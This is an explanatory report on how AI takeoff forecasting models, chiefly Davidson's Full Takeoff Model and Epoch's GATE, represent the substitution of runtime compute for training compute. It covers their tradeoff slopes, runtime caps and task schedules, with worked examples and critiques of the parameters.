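# Trading runtime compute for training compute in AI takeoff models: parameters, evidence and sensitivity

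## Buying capability with training or with runtime

AI takeoff models simulate the transition from AI that does a small part of the world's work to AI that can do all of it. Several of them forecast what AI can do from the amount of compute that goes into it. AI systems use compute during training and again each time they work on a task. Up to a limit, runtime compute can substitute for training compute, so a weaker system given more time or more attempts can match a stronger one given less. In a forecast that allows for this, AI reaches a given level of ability with a smaller training run, and therefore earlier. How much earlier depends largely on how much extra runtime compute replaces a given amount of training compute, and on how far the substitution can go.

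### A cost paid once and a cost paid per use

Training sets an AI system's parameters (its "weights", which can number in the trillions) by repeatedly adjusting them using data. Training compute is the computation a developer uses once to produce a model. The usual unit is the floating-point operation (FLOP), a single step of arithmetic. Runtime compute, which much of the literature calls inference compute, is the computation the trained model uses each time it works on a task.

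*GATE* (2025), which presents the research institute Epoch AI's model of AI automation and growth, treats training as a fixed cost and runtime as a variable cost. Training is like research and development in that it yields a set of weights that the owner can copy to any number of machines without training again. A firm that runs a model on a million documents pays for runtime on each one, but its training cost stays the same. In practice, training and runtime overlap. Developers fine-tune models after release, use intermediate versions while training continues, and experiment with systems that update their weights on each new input. Epoch keeps the distinction because these practices don't remove the difference between fixed and recurring costs.

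A FLOP achieves more today than it did five years ago because algorithms have improved. Modellers therefore count effective compute, which is physical compute multiplied by algorithmic efficiency relative to a base year. If algorithms in 2025 are ten times as efficient as those in 2020, then 10²⁵ FLOP in 2025 count as 10²⁶ effective FLOP. Epoch's *GATE* cites studies finding that the compute needed to reach a fixed benchmark score halves every 9 to 16 months. At that rate, algorithms alone add a factor of ten in roughly two and a half to four and a half years. A factor of ten is one order of magnitude (OOM), so two OOMs are a factor of 100 and half an OOM is a factor of about 3.2.

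Representing all algorithmic progress with one multiplier is a strong simplification. It leaves out the supply of data and treats an improvement as equally valuable at every scale of training, which Epoch lists among its model's limitations.

### From compute to a date

Epoch took part of its design from an earlier simulation, the Full Takeoff Model. Its creator, Tom Davidson, assumes in *What a Compute-Centric Framework Says About Takeoff Speeds* (2023) that some amount of compute, perhaps an enormous one, would have been enough to train AI that can do every cognitive task even with 2020 algorithms, and that better algorithms only reduce this amount.

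At each time step, the simulation multiplies the money spent on the largest training run by the FLOP that a dollar buys and by the efficiency of the algorithms. The product is the run's effective compute, which a fixed schedule converts into the share of tasks that AI can do. Two parameters describe the schedule. The first is the full-automation training requirement, the effective training compute at which AI can perform all the tasks in the model without extra runtime. Davidson's best guess is 10³⁶ FLOP at 2020 efficiency. The second is the effective FLOP gap, which his report defines as the number of OOMs of effective training compute between AI that can do 20% of tasks and AI that can do all of them. His best guess is 4 OOMs, which puts the 20% mark at 10³² FLOP. In the full *Takeoff speeds report*, Davidson weights each task by what people earned for doing it in 2020.

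As AI takes over tasks in chip design and algorithm research, chips and algorithms improve faster, and a growing economy leaves more money for the next training run. In Davidson's best-guess scenario, going from 20% to 100% takes about twelve years without this feedback and about five years with it.

The simulation's two relevant outputs are the date of full automation and the takeoff length. Davidson's report defines takeoff length as the number of years between AI that could readily automate 20% of cognitive tasks and AI that could readily automate all of them. "Readily" means that organisations could profitably adapt their work to the AI within a year if they made it a priority. From 10,000 random draws of the parameters, Davidson reports a median date of 2043 and, among draws where full automation arrives before 2100, a median takeoff length of 2.9 years. *Description of the Full Takeoff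 Model*, by Epoch, which programmed the simulation, reports 2045 and 3.6 years. Readers can enter their own parameter values on the website introduced in Epoch AI's *An Interactive Model of AI Takeoff Speeds*.

Davidson distinguishes between performing a task and automating it. AI can perform a task as soon as one copy can do it, but it can automate the task only when there is enough runtime compute to replace every person who does it. An AI that could perform half of all tasks, on computers with room for a single copy, could not automate them. Modellers express the supply of runtime compute in digital workers. A digital worker is the runtime compute that does as much of a task as one human worker, so the number of digital workers on a task is the runtime compute assigned to it divided by that amount. Runtime compute therefore matters in a takeoff model even if nobody trades it for training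 compute.

### The curve of equal capability

A chess engine plays better when it has more computation per move, because it can search deeper. Language models can also use more runtime compute to perform better, either by reasoning at length before they answer or by producing many answers from which a checker picks the best. Davidson cites an OpenAI result on mathematics problems, where generating 100 solutions and choosing among them improved performance as much as a thirtyfold increase in model size. Villalobos and Atkinson (2023) note in *Trading off compute in training and inference* that developers can also make the opposite trade by pruning a model, which means deleting some of its weights so that it uses less runtime compute but performs somewhat worse.

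Suppose that a task is just within reach of a model trained with 10³¹ effective FLOP and run in the ordinary way. Suppose also that each tenfold cut in training calls for a hundredfold rise in runtime. Then these combinations are equivalent:

| Effective training compute (FLOP) | Runtime per task, as a multiple of the ordinary amount |
|---|---|
| 10³¹ | 1 |
| 3.2 × 10³⁰ | 10 |
| 10³⁰ | 100 |

When training compute is plotted on the vertical axis and runtime compute on the horizontal, both in OOMs, the combinations that give equal capability lie on a straight line that slopes down to the right. Harder tasks have their own lines, further up.

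The tradeoff slope, *m*, is the number of OOMs of extra runtime compute needed to replace one OOM of training compute at equal performance. In the table, *m* is 2. A higher *m* makes runtime compute a less efficient substitute for training compute. The name can mislead, because on a graph with training compute on the vertical axis, as in Epoch's *GATE*, the line falls by 1/*m* OOMs for each OOM of extra runtime compute, so a flatter line means a higher *m*.

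The trade-off also holds only over a limited range. A model too weak for a task may fail at it however many attempts it gets. Epoch AI's *Optimally Allocating Compute Between Inference and Training* lists a maximum span for each technique. For tree search, the method chess engines use, it is 1.6 OOMs in both training and runtime compute. The runtime cap, which Epoch writes as ι_max (iota-max), is the largest factor by which a modeller lets runtime compute per task increase in place of training compute.

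Together the slope and the cap fix the most that runtime can do. Raising runtime by a factor *r* has the same effect on capability as multiplying training compute by *r* to the power 1/*m*. With the cap in place of *r*, and with both sides in OOMs, this becomes the training-equivalent gain, the most training that extra runtime can replace:

training-equivalent gain (in OOMs) = log₁₀(runtime cap) / *m*

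Epoch's example in *GATE* has a largest training run of 10³⁰ FLOP, a slope of 2 and a cap of 100. The cap allows two OOMs of extra runtime compute, which at a slope of 2 replace one OOM of training compute. The system can therefore match a model trained with 10³¹ FLOP that uses no extra runtime compute. With a slope of 1 and the same cap, it would match one trained with 10³² FLOP.

Runtime compute is traded for training compute separately for each task. With a cap of 100, tasks the model can already do need the usual amount of runtime compute, a task that would otherwise require 3.2 × 10³⁰ FLOP of training needs ten times as much, and only tasks at the limit of the tradeoff need a hundred times as much. No amount of runtime compute makes tasks beyond that limit possible.

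Whether a smaller or larger training run uses less compute in total depends on how much work the system will do. For a task at the edge in Epoch's example, the smaller training run saves 9 × 10³⁰ FLOP. If a digital worker ordinarily uses 10¹⁶ FLOP per second, which is Davidson's figure for AI that can do everything, each worker then uses about 3 × 10²⁵ extra FLOP per year. The extra runtime compute cancels the saving after about 300,000 digital-worker-years, and beyond that the larger training run would have used less compute in total. A developer who expects heavy use may go further and overtrain the model, which means training it beyond the point that minimises training compute for its performance, so that it uses less compute to run.

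### Why there is runtime to spare

The trade would hardly matter to a forecast if runtime were scarce, but Davidson argues that it will be abundant. His best guesses are 10³⁶ FLOP to train AI that can do all cognitive tasks and 10¹⁶ FLOP per second to run one copy. Computers that deliver 10³⁶ FLOP in a year deliver about 3 × 10²⁸ per second, enough to run about 3 trillion copies. Davidson, with further assumptions, puts the number at about 10 trillion. He cares most about automating research on algorithms, because it speeds up everything else, and in 2023 he counted only tens of thousands of people doing it for the most advanced systems. In footnotes to the Open Philanthropy edition, he adds that runtime is rarely a bottleneck to automation in his simulations. Counting the tasks that AI could automate, instead of those it can perform, usually changes the takeoff length by less than a year.

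So the surplus can be used to raise capability, but it shrinks quickly. Suppose the largest run so far is 10³⁵ FLOP, one OOM short, and the world's compute is smaller in the same proportion. That compute could run about 1 trillion copies at the ordinary rate. At a slope of 2, each copy needs 100 times the runtime compute, which leaves 10 billion copies, still more than the human population. At 10³⁴ FLOP, two OOMs short, the same arithmetic leaves 10 million, which is far too few to replace all workers but still hundreds of times the number of algorithm researchers. Davidson thinks the trade could cut the training run needed for full automation by 1 to 3 OOMs, possibly more, and including it brought his best-guess date forward by about five years.

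The argument depends on a high training requirement. If 10²⁸ FLOP were enough to train such a system, the same amount of compute would run only about 30,000 copies for a year, and a hundredfold increase in runtime compute per copy would reduce that to 300. Davidson warns that if the training requirement is below 10²⁸ FLOP, there may be too few copies to speed up research much, even before anyone trades runtime for training. Whoever deploys the system must also supply the extra runtime compute. GovAI's *Inference Scaling and AI Governance* points to fewer copies running at once and a higher price for the first human-level systems.

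### Slopes stated upside down

Sources state the slope in opposite directions. Epoch's *GATE* uses Villalobos and Atkinson's range of 1 to 2 OOMs of runtime compute for about 1 OOM of training compute. *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance*, a Forethought essay that cites the same work, equates 1 OOM of runtime with 0.5 to 1 OOM of training. These ranges are reciprocals, so they agree, but they are not interchangeable in a formula. With a cap of 100, using 0.5 as *m* in the gain formula would give 4 OOMs instead of the correct 1, and 4 OOMs is Davidson's entire effective FLOP gap. From here on, the slope always means OOMs of extra runtime per OOM of training saved, and figures from other sources are converted to match.

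Even Davidson's own examples differ in slope. In the main text of his summary, he offsets a training run 10 times too small with 100 times the thinking time, a slope of 2. In a footnote to the Open Philanthropy edition, he trades 2 OOMs of runtime for 2 OOMs of training, a slope of 1. He offers both as illustrations, not estimates.

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) paper *Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds* compares two levels of training compute on GPQA-diamond, a test of hard science questions. With a tenth of the training compute, a model needed 1.6 million tokens (the units in which it reads and writes text) to reach the score that the other reached with 111,300. MIRI gives the difference as 1.4 OOMs, but the ratio of the two counts is about 14, or just under 1.2 OOMs. The slope in FLOP is lower still if the model with less training is also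 smaller, because a smaller model takes less computation per token.

The training-equivalent gain can also be confused with the "compute-equivalent gain". Epoch AI's *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* uses the latter to measure techniques such as teaching a finished model to use a tool, and finds gains of typically 5 to 30 times, or 0.7 to 1.5 OOMs. In most cases Epoch reviewed, the cost of running the model did not change, so the compute-equivalent gain does not measure the effect of extra runtime and cannot stand in for the training-equivalent gain.

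## How the Full Takeoff Model encodes the trade

At each time step, the Full Takeoff Model compares the effective compute of the largest training run with the amount each task requires. It uses any shortfall to calculate how much runtime compute the task needs, then checks that amount against the world's supply.

### The size of the largest run

Davidson models spending on the largest training run as world spending on AI compute multiplied by the fraction of that compute that goes into a single run. He guessed in 2023 that developers could still raise the fraction by 3 to 4 OOMs, and that by 2030 they could raise it by only 1 to 2 OOMs. Both quantities grow faster after "wake-up", his term for when companies and governments recognise what AI is worth. The fraction then triples each year until it reaches a limit, and world spending on AI compute doubles about every three years. Spending on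 one run stops growing at about 1% of world output.

His main text sets wake-up, a basic parameter, at the point where AI can readily automate 6% of tasks, but a footnote to the Open Philanthropy edition sets it at 3%.

In Davidson's fit to past data, each doubling of cumulative spending on hardware research brings about five doublings of FLOP per dollar, and each doubling for software research brings about 1.25 doublings of algorithmic efficiency. Without help from AI, these factors together increase the size of the largest training run by about 0.7 OOMs a year at first, and by about 0.4 OOMs a year once the fraction has stopped rising. At those rates, extra runtime that replaces one OOM of training saves 1.4 to 2.5 years of growth in training runs. It saves less time when AI speeds up research, because training runs then grow faster.

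### What each task requires

Davidson's best guesses of 10³⁶ FLOP for full automation and 4 OOMs for the effective FLOP gap fix only two points on the schedule, at 100% and 20% of tasks. The model's code fills in the others with a formula. It takes one seventh of the gap, measured in OOMs, as its unit. The 50% mark lies four units below the full-automation training requirement, the 20% mark seven units below, the 10% mark 8.5, the 5% mark 9.5 and the easiest task 10.5. Between these marks the code draws straight lines on a logarithmic scale. With a gap of 4 OOMs, the unit is 4/7 of an OOM and the schedule looks like this:

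| Share of tasks that AI can perform | Effective training compute (FLOP) |
|---|---|
| 100% | 10³⁶ |
| 50% | 5.2 × 10³³ |
| 20% | 10³² |
| 10% | 1.4 × 10³¹ |
| 5% | 3.7 × 10³⁰ |
| The easiest task | 10³⁰ |

On this schedule, a 10³⁴ FLOP training run is enough for about 56% of tasks, and a 10³⁵ FLOP run for about 78%. A training-equivalent gain of one OOM would therefore let the smaller run cover about 78% of tasks, if there is enough runtime compute.

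Neither of the two best guesses has much evidence behind it. The figure of 10³⁶ comes from the "biological anchors" framework, which estimates training requirements partly by comparison with the computation that brains perform. Davidson also ran the simulation with a distribution whose median is about 10³¹. He bases the gap on several rough clues. GPT-3's training run was about 300 times the size of GPT-2's, and he guesses that two more improvements of that size might cross the gap, which suggests about 5 OOMs. The relation between brain size and IQ in humans suggests about 2 OOMs. The gap should be narrower if jobs are hard to automate in part, since AI that can profitably do a fifth of the work would already be close to doing all of it. The gap should be wider if the hardest tasks require training on very long pieces of work. He settles on 4 OOMs and considers anything from 1 to 8 plausible.

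Each task also has a runtime requirement, the FLOP per second that one digital worker uses on it. The code uses the same formula for these requirements, but with a separate top value and a separate gap, so easier tasks need less compute per worker. The default top value is about 1.67 × 10¹⁶ FLOP per second, though Davidson's summary gives it as 10¹⁶. The training and runtime requirements both assume 2020 algorithms, so better algorithms reduce the physical compute needed for each.

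In the diagram that opens *Description of the Full Takeoff Model*, the largest training run drives two separate kinds of automation, one for goods and services and one for research and development. Davidson gives research tasks slightly lower training requirements than the rest of the economy, so by the time AI can automate 20% of the economy, it may already have automated 40% of research tasks, which speeds up progress.

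### The rule for a run that falls short

Davidson explains the trade through examples. With *T* for the effective compute of the largest run, *Tᵢ* for the training requirement of task *i*, *rᵢ* for its ordinary runtime requirement and *m* for the tradeoff slope, the rule that the examples imply is:

runtime per digital worker on task *i* = *rᵢ* × (*Tᵢ* / *T*)^*m*, when *T* is smaller than *Tᵢ*

When *T* is at least *Tᵢ*, the requirement is *rᵢ*. AI cannot do the task if the multiplier (*Tᵢ* / *T*)^*m* exceeds the runtime cap.

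Davidson's two illustrations, with slopes of 2 and 1, both fit this rule with a multiplier of 100. The illustration with a slope of 1 is in the footnote to the Open Philanthropy edition. In it, an AI trained with 10³⁴ FLOP gets enough compute to run 100 billion copies of a system trained with 10³⁶ FLOP, and does the work of 1 billion of those copies.

Neither example shows which slope the simulation uses. Davidson's summary gives no best-guess, conservative or aggressive values for the slope or the cap. He lists those values separately and explains the ones he prefers in the model's online playground. Anyone reproducing his results has to take the settings from those sources, because the slope in the text's examples could be off by a factor of two.

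Davidson's wording of the cap is also easy to misread. In his list of the model's most important parameters, he describes the cap on the trade as how far longer thinking can reduce the training requirement for full automation. This limits the training-equivalent gain. The runtime cap in OOMs is that limit in OOMs multiplied by the slope. At a slope of 1, Davidson's range of 1 to 3 OOMs corresponds to a runtime cap between a factor of 10 and a factor of 1,000. At a slope of 2, the runtime cap is between a factor of 100 and a factor of 1 million.

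The parameter's three values also set the distribution for the random draws. Davidson gives half the probability to values between the conservative setting and the best guess, and half to values between the best guess and the aggressive setting, spread evenly on a logarithmic scale within each half. No draw can fall outside the two extremes. "Aggressive" means a faster takeoff, which for some parameters goes with a later date for full automation.

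Davidson's draft had the trade switched off. In *Takeoff speed report, reviewer questions*, a reviewer objected that the results were very sensitive to this setting and that developers would almost certainly make the trade in practice. The reviewer also quoted Davidson's remark that experiments support the trade for at least a few OOMs, while theory seems to support it almost without limit. The reviewer saw no conflict between the two and pointed to a theoretical model in which the trade stops at about 3 OOMs. The published version includes the trade, and Davidson names it as one reason his median date of 2043 is ten years earlier than the biological anchors framework's.

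### From performing a task to automating it

Extra runtime compute can let AI perform a task but leave too few copies to automate it. The *Takeoff speeds report* gives the example that if people write a billion emails a day, AI has automated email only when it can write more than a billion equally good ones a day. As automation spreads, automating the remaining work takes more copies, because people who no longer write email move to other jobs. If they all take up programming, AI needs more copies to replace the programmers.

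The trade makes this requirement harder to meet because each digital worker on a difficult task uses more compute. Davidson relies on his estimate of about 10 trillion copies being large enough to offset the increase.

How well that supply holds up depends on the slope. If the compute for running AI shrinks in proportion to the largest run, the numbers are:

| Largest run (effective FLOP) | Copies at the ordinary rate | Digital workers, slope 1 | Digital workers, slope 2 |
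|---|---|---|---|
| 10³⁶ | 10 trillion | 10 trillion | 10 trillion |
| 10³⁵ | 1 trillion | 100 billion | 10 billion |
| 10³⁴ | 100 billion | 1 billion | 10 million |
| 10³³ | 10 billion | 10 million | 10,000 |

Davidson's footnote matches the row for 10³⁴ at a slope of 1. The *Takeoff speeds report* treats 10 billion copies as the point where AI's collective cognitive ability significantly exceeds humanity's. At a slope of 2, a run one OOM short can just run 10 billion copies, and a run two OOMs short can run only a thousandth as many. The runtime cap doesn't affect these results. A cap of a million would allow a shortfall of 3 OOMs at a slope of 2, but a run that far short would provide only 10,000 digital workers, which is about the number of people who worked on the most advanced algorithms in 2023 and far too few to run an economy.

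The table is too pessimistic in one respect, because it applies the hardest task's runtime multiplier to every task. With a training run of 10³⁴ FLOP, 56% of tasks need no extra runtime compute. The training requirements of the other 44% are spread evenly between 10³⁴ and 10³⁶ FLOP on a logarithmic scale. At a slope of 1, these tasks need about 21 times the ordinary runtime compute on average, and only the hardest needs 100 times. If workers are distributed across tasks by economic weight, and all tasks have the same ordinary runtime requirement, the average across the economy is about 10 times, so the same compute supports about 10 billion digital workers instead of 1 billion. At a slope of 2, the average is about 480 times, which leaves about 200 million. A two-OOM shortfall in training compute therefore looks manageable at a slope of 1, but at a slope of 2 it still leaves too few digital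 workers to replace everyone.

Price could also prevent the trade. The *Takeoff speeds report* assumes that once AI can do a task, it will do it more cheaply than a person. Its evidence is that a chip with about 10¹⁴ FLOP per second rents for $1 an hour, so a brain's worth of compute, at 10¹⁵ FLOP per second, costs about $10 an hour. On the same chips, a system that needs 10¹⁶ FLOP per second would cost $100 an hour, and one that needs a hundred times more runtime compute than that would cost $10,000 an hour.

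However, a world that can afford the training run must have much cheaper effective compute than that. Davidson limits a single run to about 1% of world output, or roughly $1 trillion. If $1 trillion buys 10³⁴ effective FLOP, an hour of ordinary work at 10¹⁶ FLOP per second costs about a third of a cent. An hour of work on the hardest task, two OOMs out of reach, costs about 36 cents at a slope of 1 and $36 at a slope of 2. Since $36 is in the range of human hourly wages, the hardest tasks might not be worth automating in this way at a slope of 2. In Davidson's simulations, AI that can do everything usually arrives before training runs get that expensive, which makes runtime cheaper still.

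Automation by AI feeds back into research. Davidson's simplified account assumes that when AI takes over a share *x* of tasks, people concentrate on the rest, which multiplies output by at least 1/(1 − *x*). With unlimited AI copies and his best guess for how much the remaining human tasks slow the work, the multiplier is the cube of this minimum. If extra runtime raises the automated share from 56% to 78%, the minimum multiplier doubles from 2.3 to 4.6, and the maximum rises from about 12 to about 95. The gain from the trade should be closer to the minimum, because the trade uses up copies that the maximum assumes are unlimited. These multipliers describe an immediate boost, and further advances become harder to find over time.

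In a footnote to the Open Philanthropy edition, Davidson has AI for software research use up to about 20% of the world's compute after wake-up. Even at 10³⁴ FLOP and a slope of 2, a fifth of the 10 million digital workers in the table is 2 million, many times the number of human researchers he counts. The trade can therefore speed up research while the wider economy still lacks the runtime compute to benefit from it.

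### Objections to the requirement estimates

Oddly, if the 20% mark is held fixed, the formula that fills in the schedule lowers the training requirement for the easiest tasks when the requirement for the hardest tasks rises. Suppose the hardest tasks need 1,000 times as much training as Davidson thinks, while the 20% mark stays at 10³² FLOP. The full-automation requirement becomes 10³⁹ FLOP, the gap becomes 7 OOMs and the unit in the formula becomes a whole OOM. The 5% mark then falls more than tenfold, from 3.7 × 10³⁰ to 3.2 × 10²⁹ FLOP, without any new evidence about those tasks. In the simulation, wake-up then comes about two and a half years earlier and brings a surge of investment.

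One way to fix this is to set the lower marks as fixed fractions of the 20% mark, so that they no longer move with the gap. The same revision then doesn't change the wake-up date, and takeoff lasts about 11 years instead of about 8.6. The original formula can be defended on the grounds that if tasks are bunched closely above the 20% mark, they are probably bunched closely below it too. This is plausible as a general tendency, but it doesn't apply to someone who has learned something specific about the hard tasks, and the model has no separate parameter for that person's belief.

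*Takeoff speed report, reviewer questions* also questions the evidence for the gap itself. The reviewer argues that AI's progress within one field is weak evidence of the distance between the easiest and hardest economically useful tasks. AI has crossed the whole human range in some games and has hardly started on other kinds of work. Comparisons between fields are more relevant, but the reviewer reads them as lower bounds, so averaging them underestimates the gap. The reviewer suggests that the true gap could exceed 8 OOMs if the economy needs both the easiest language tasks and the hardest tasks learned by trial and error.

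A wider gap would weaken the trade. If the gap were 8 OOMs and the full-automation requirement stayed at 10³⁶, the harder half of all tasks would be spread over about 4.6 OOMs instead of 2.3. One OOM of training-equivalent gain would then add about 11% of tasks instead of 22%.

The same reviewer doubts that a fixed multiplier on compute can represent better algorithms. The transformer, which language models now use, had an advantage over the older LSTM design that grew with the size of the training run. From measurements of both designs, the reviewer calculates that a fixed multiplier estimated at 10²⁴ FLOP would understate the advantage at 10³⁶ FLOP by a factor of about 150. One such change is weak evidence for a general law, and the calculation extrapolates far beyond the training runs anyone has tested. But an error in the multiplier matters more when the model allows the trade, because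 the rule raises the shortfall to the power *m*. If the model overstates the shortfall for a task by two OOMs, it overstates the runtime compute by four OOMs when *m* is 2.

Finally, the parameters may depend on one another. If companies find it hard to fit AI into their work, the effective FLOP gap could be wider and AI could be a poorer substitute for the people who remain. Companies might also want only systems that are cheap to run, and few would then pay for a hundred times the usual runtime compute, however well the technique works. Davidson reports that, for a fixed training requirement, a wider gap slows takeoff but brings full automation forward, because useful AI arrives earlier and speeds up research. But the model can produce both a slower takeoff and later full automation when the gap is 7 OOMs, AI substitutes less well for people in research, and the trade is switched off. Davidson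 builds some correlations into his random draws, but none of the three he calls most important involves the trade.

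## How GATE encodes the trade

GATE, Epoch's 2025 model, uses the same rule for extra runtime that Davidson's examples imply, but differs in how it sets the amount used. In the Full Takeoff Model, spending on the largest training run follows preset rules. GATE instead has a social planner, an imaginary decision-maker that economists use to work out the best outcome an economy could reach. Each year the planner divides the world's effective compute between training AI and running it, and world output between consumption and investment, to maximize the discounted value of consumption. Any compute used to let AI think for longer is therefore unavailable for training.

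Extra runtime also has a weaker link to research than in Davidson's model, where AI takes over research tasks directly. GATE measures research on chips and algorithms in dollars. Extra runtime can speed up this research only by raising world output, part of which the planner then invests in it.

In its launch post for *GATE*, Epoch writes that training and runtime together determine which tasks AI can automate and what automating them costs. In the paper, equation 2 determines whether AI can automate a task, and equation 15 determines how much runtime compute the task needs.

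### Which tasks are within reach

GATE has a single training run that never ends. The planner adds effective compute to it every year, and the size of the largest run is the total so far. Epoch defends this simplification in *GATE* on the grounds that training budgets grow exponentially, so recent additions dominate the total. Equation 2 then raises the run's capability to allow for extra runtime:

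capability = *T* × ι^(1/*m*)

Here *T* is the effective compute in the largest run, *m* is the tradeoff slope, and ι is the multiple of the minimum runtime that a task may use. The paper instead uses C_T for the largest run and *T* for the training requirement for full automation. Epoch AI's model documentation uses the runtime cap directly in place of ι.

Equation 13 converts capability into the share of tasks that AI can automate. GATE starts in 2025 with AI already doing 10% of tasks. The share stays there until capability reaches a threshold. It then rises in a straight line against the logarithm of capability until it reaches 100% at the full-automation training requirement, which is 10³⁶·⁵ FLOP by default. Between those two points:

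share of tasks = 0.1 + 0.9 × (OOMs of capability above the threshold) / Δ

Epoch calls Δ the FLOP gap, the number of OOMs between the threshold and full automation. It starts at a lower level of automation than Davidson's gap, which starts at 20% of tasks. Users set Δ as a fraction of the distance between the largest training run at the start of 2025 (5 × 10²⁵ FLOP) and the full-automation requirement. That distance is 10.8 OOMs and the default fraction is 0.55, so Δ is about 5.9 OOMs and the threshold is about 3.6 × 10³⁰ FLOP. Above the threshold, each OOM of capability adds about 15% of tasks. On Davidson's schedule, an OOM adds about 12% of tasks between the 10% and 20% marks and about 22% among the hardest half.

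Every task in GATE has the same slope and cap, so extra runtime compute reduces the training compute needed for both the threshold and full automation by the same number of OOMs, equal to the training-equivalent gain. The trade therefore brings automation forward without narrowing the gap between the threshold and full automation.

The paper has two small discrepancies in how it derives this line. The heading above Epoch's explanation gives the gap fraction as 0.52, but the table and the calculation give 0.55. The formula for the fraction measures the gap from the 20% mark, but equation 13 measures it from the point where the share first rises above 10%. Read literally, the formula would make Δ about 6.7 OOMs and lower the threshold to about 6.6 × 10²⁹ FLOP.

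The gap between GATE's full-automation requirement and Davidson's 10³⁶ FLOP is larger than it looks, because GATE measures algorithmic efficiency relative to 2025 and Davidson measures it relative to 2020. At the rates of algorithmic progress that Epoch cites, five years of progress amounts to 1.1 to 2 OOMs, which would put GATE's default between 10³⁷·⁶ and 10³⁸·⁵ FLOP in Davidson's units. Both models' requirements come from the biological anchors framework, so the difference is probably a side effect of the later base year rather than a considered view that full automation is harder.

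### What a task costs

Equation 14 counts digital workers in the usual way, by dividing a task's runtime compute by what one worker needs. Equation 15 gives that requirement:

runtime per digital worker on task *i* = max(1, *Tᵢ* / *T*)^*m* × 10^(γ₀ + γ₁*i*)

The index *i* runs from 0 for the easiest task to 1 for the hardest. *Tᵢ* is the capability at which task *i* comes within reach under equation 13. The factor on the right is the task's minimum runtime, where γ₀ (gamma-zero) sets the level for the easiest task and γ₁ (gamma-one) sets how many OOMs the minimum rises from the easiest task to the hardest. The factor on the left is the same runtime multiplier as in the Full Takeoff Model, and it never falls below 1.

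The table follows a task that requires 10³¹ FLOP, with GATE's default slope of 2 and cap of 100,000:

| Largest run (effective FLOP) | Capability at the cap, from equation 2 | Runtime multiplier, from equation 15 | Can AI do the task? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10³¹ | 3.2 × 10³³ | 1 | Yes, at minimum runtime |
| 10³⁰ | 3.2 × 10³² | 100 | Yes |
| 10²⁹ | 3.2 × 10³¹ | 10,000 | Yes |
| 3.2 × 10²⁸ | 10³¹ | 100,000 | Yes, but only just |
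| 10²⁸ | 3.2 × 10³⁰ | 1,000,000 | No |

Equations 2 and 15 agree at the limit as long as they use the same slope, *m*. Equation 2 puts a task within reach when *Tᵢ* is at most *T* × cap^(1/*m*). Dividing both sides by *T* and raising them to the power *m* gives (*Tᵢ* / *T*)^*m* ≤ cap, and the left side is the multiplier in equation 15. A task is therefore within reach exactly when its multiplier is no higher than the cap. If a modeller used a slope of 1 in equation 2 and 2 in equation 15, the model would allow tasks with multipliers as high as the square of the cap.

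On its own, equation 15 gives a finite runtime requirement for every task, including the one in the table's last row. GATE excludes tasks like that one with a separate constraint, equation 21, which sets runtime compute to zero for any task beyond the automatable share. The planner can't automate these tasks by adding runtime compute, only by doing a larger training run.

The minimum runtime also leaves out an inefficiency. A very large model might use more compute on a simple task than a small one would need, so keeping older, smaller models for simple work could save compute. GATE assumes that the newest model does everything, and Epoch expects this to have a very modest effect on the results.

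The single multiplier for algorithmic progress matters more. It makes training and running AI more effective by the same factor, and the slope and cap stay constant throughout a simulation, which normally covers 80 years. Some techniques help only training or only running. In Epoch's example, distillation, which trains a small model to imitate a large one, reduces the compute needed to use an existing ability without doing much to extend what AI can do.

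Epoch also cites work suggesting that the time needed to move data between chips could severely limit training beyond 10²⁸ to 10³¹ FLOP, well short of the default requirement for full automation. Many separate attempts at a task can run in parallel, so such a limit might constrain runtime less than training. Extra runtime would then be worth more than GATE allows, because its single measure of compute can't represent the difference.

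### Why the planner uses the full cap

The planner in *GATE* chooses how much compute goes to training and how much goes to each task, but doesn't choose ι. Epoch sets ι to the cap from the start and argues that this has no downside. The argument depends on ι not appearing in equation 15, so raising it from 10 to 100,000 leaves the runtime requirement of every task unchanged and only adds to the tasks that AI may do. The planner can still leave people on a newly feasible task if digital workers would cost too much, so the best available outcome can't get worse.

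How much extra runtime the planner uses depends on the value of the extra work. GATE treats tasks as complements, so plentiful output of one is worth little while others lag behind. This gives the planner a reason to use compute on difficult tasks. For tasks that only digital workers do, the production function implies that the best number of workers is proportional to the runtime requirement raised to the power −1/(1 − ρ), where ρ (rho) measures how easily tasks substitute for one another. At the default ρ of −0.65, a task with a runtime multiplier of 100 gets about one sixteenth as many digital workers as an otherwise identical task without the multiplier, but about six times as much compute.

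A shortcut in Epoch's solver could undermine the claim that a higher cap does no harm. The solver optimises how output and compute are divided each year, but it assigns workers to tasks by formula. If people can change jobs freely, the formula spreads them evenly over the tasks that AI can't do. That is the best arrangement when digital workers are plentiful on all the other tasks. But a task that AI has only just become able to do may need 100,000 times its minimum runtime compute, so it may be best to keep people on it for a while, which GATE's production function permits. If the formula moves them away anyway, raising the cap could lower output in those years. The solver also represents digital workers at only 20 points across the range of tasks, each covering 5% of tasks. On the default settings, 5% of tasks corresponds to about a factor of 4.6 in the cap, so a smaller change may have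 no visible effect or may cause a jump. Epoch warns that optimisation errors make some runs unreliable.

Extra runtime also gives the planner a reason to keep training after every task is feasible. At a slope of 2, a run ten times larger cuts the runtime multiplier by a factor of 100 on every task that requires at least that much training. Epoch AI explains in its documentation that training compute falls to zero after full automation because its main value in the model is to increase the share of tasks that AI can do. By equation 15, though, training should keep some value until the run alone meets the full-automation requirement, which happens after extra runtime first makes every task feasible.

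GATE's paper and documentation differ on whether the model's optional uncertainty feature accounts for the trade. With the feature on, the planner doesn't know whether AI will stall at, say, half of all tasks, and drops that possibility when the evidence contradicts it. In the paper, the evidence is the size of the largest training run, without extra runtime. In the documentation, it is the share of tasks that AI can automate, which includes the effect of extra runtime. Under the paper's version, AI could pass 50% with the help of extra runtime while the planner still thought it might stall there, and the planner would invest too cautiously in the meantime.

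### The default values and their justification

These are the defaults and recommended ranges for GATE's runtime parameters:

| Parameter | Default | Range | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tradeoff slope, *m* | 2 | 1 to 4 | Villalobos and Atkinson's estimates, with roughly twofold uncertainty |
| Runtime cap, ι_max | 10⁵ | 10³ to 10⁷ | 4 OOMs of extra runtime plus 1 OOM from undoing overtraining |
| Minimum runtime for the easiest task, 10^γ₀ | 10¹⁵ FLOP a year | 10¹³ to 10¹⁷ | Software that reads printed or handwritten characters |
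| Rise in minimum runtime from the easiest to the hardest task, γ₁ | 9 OOMs | 7 to 11 | An estimate of the computation in a human brain |
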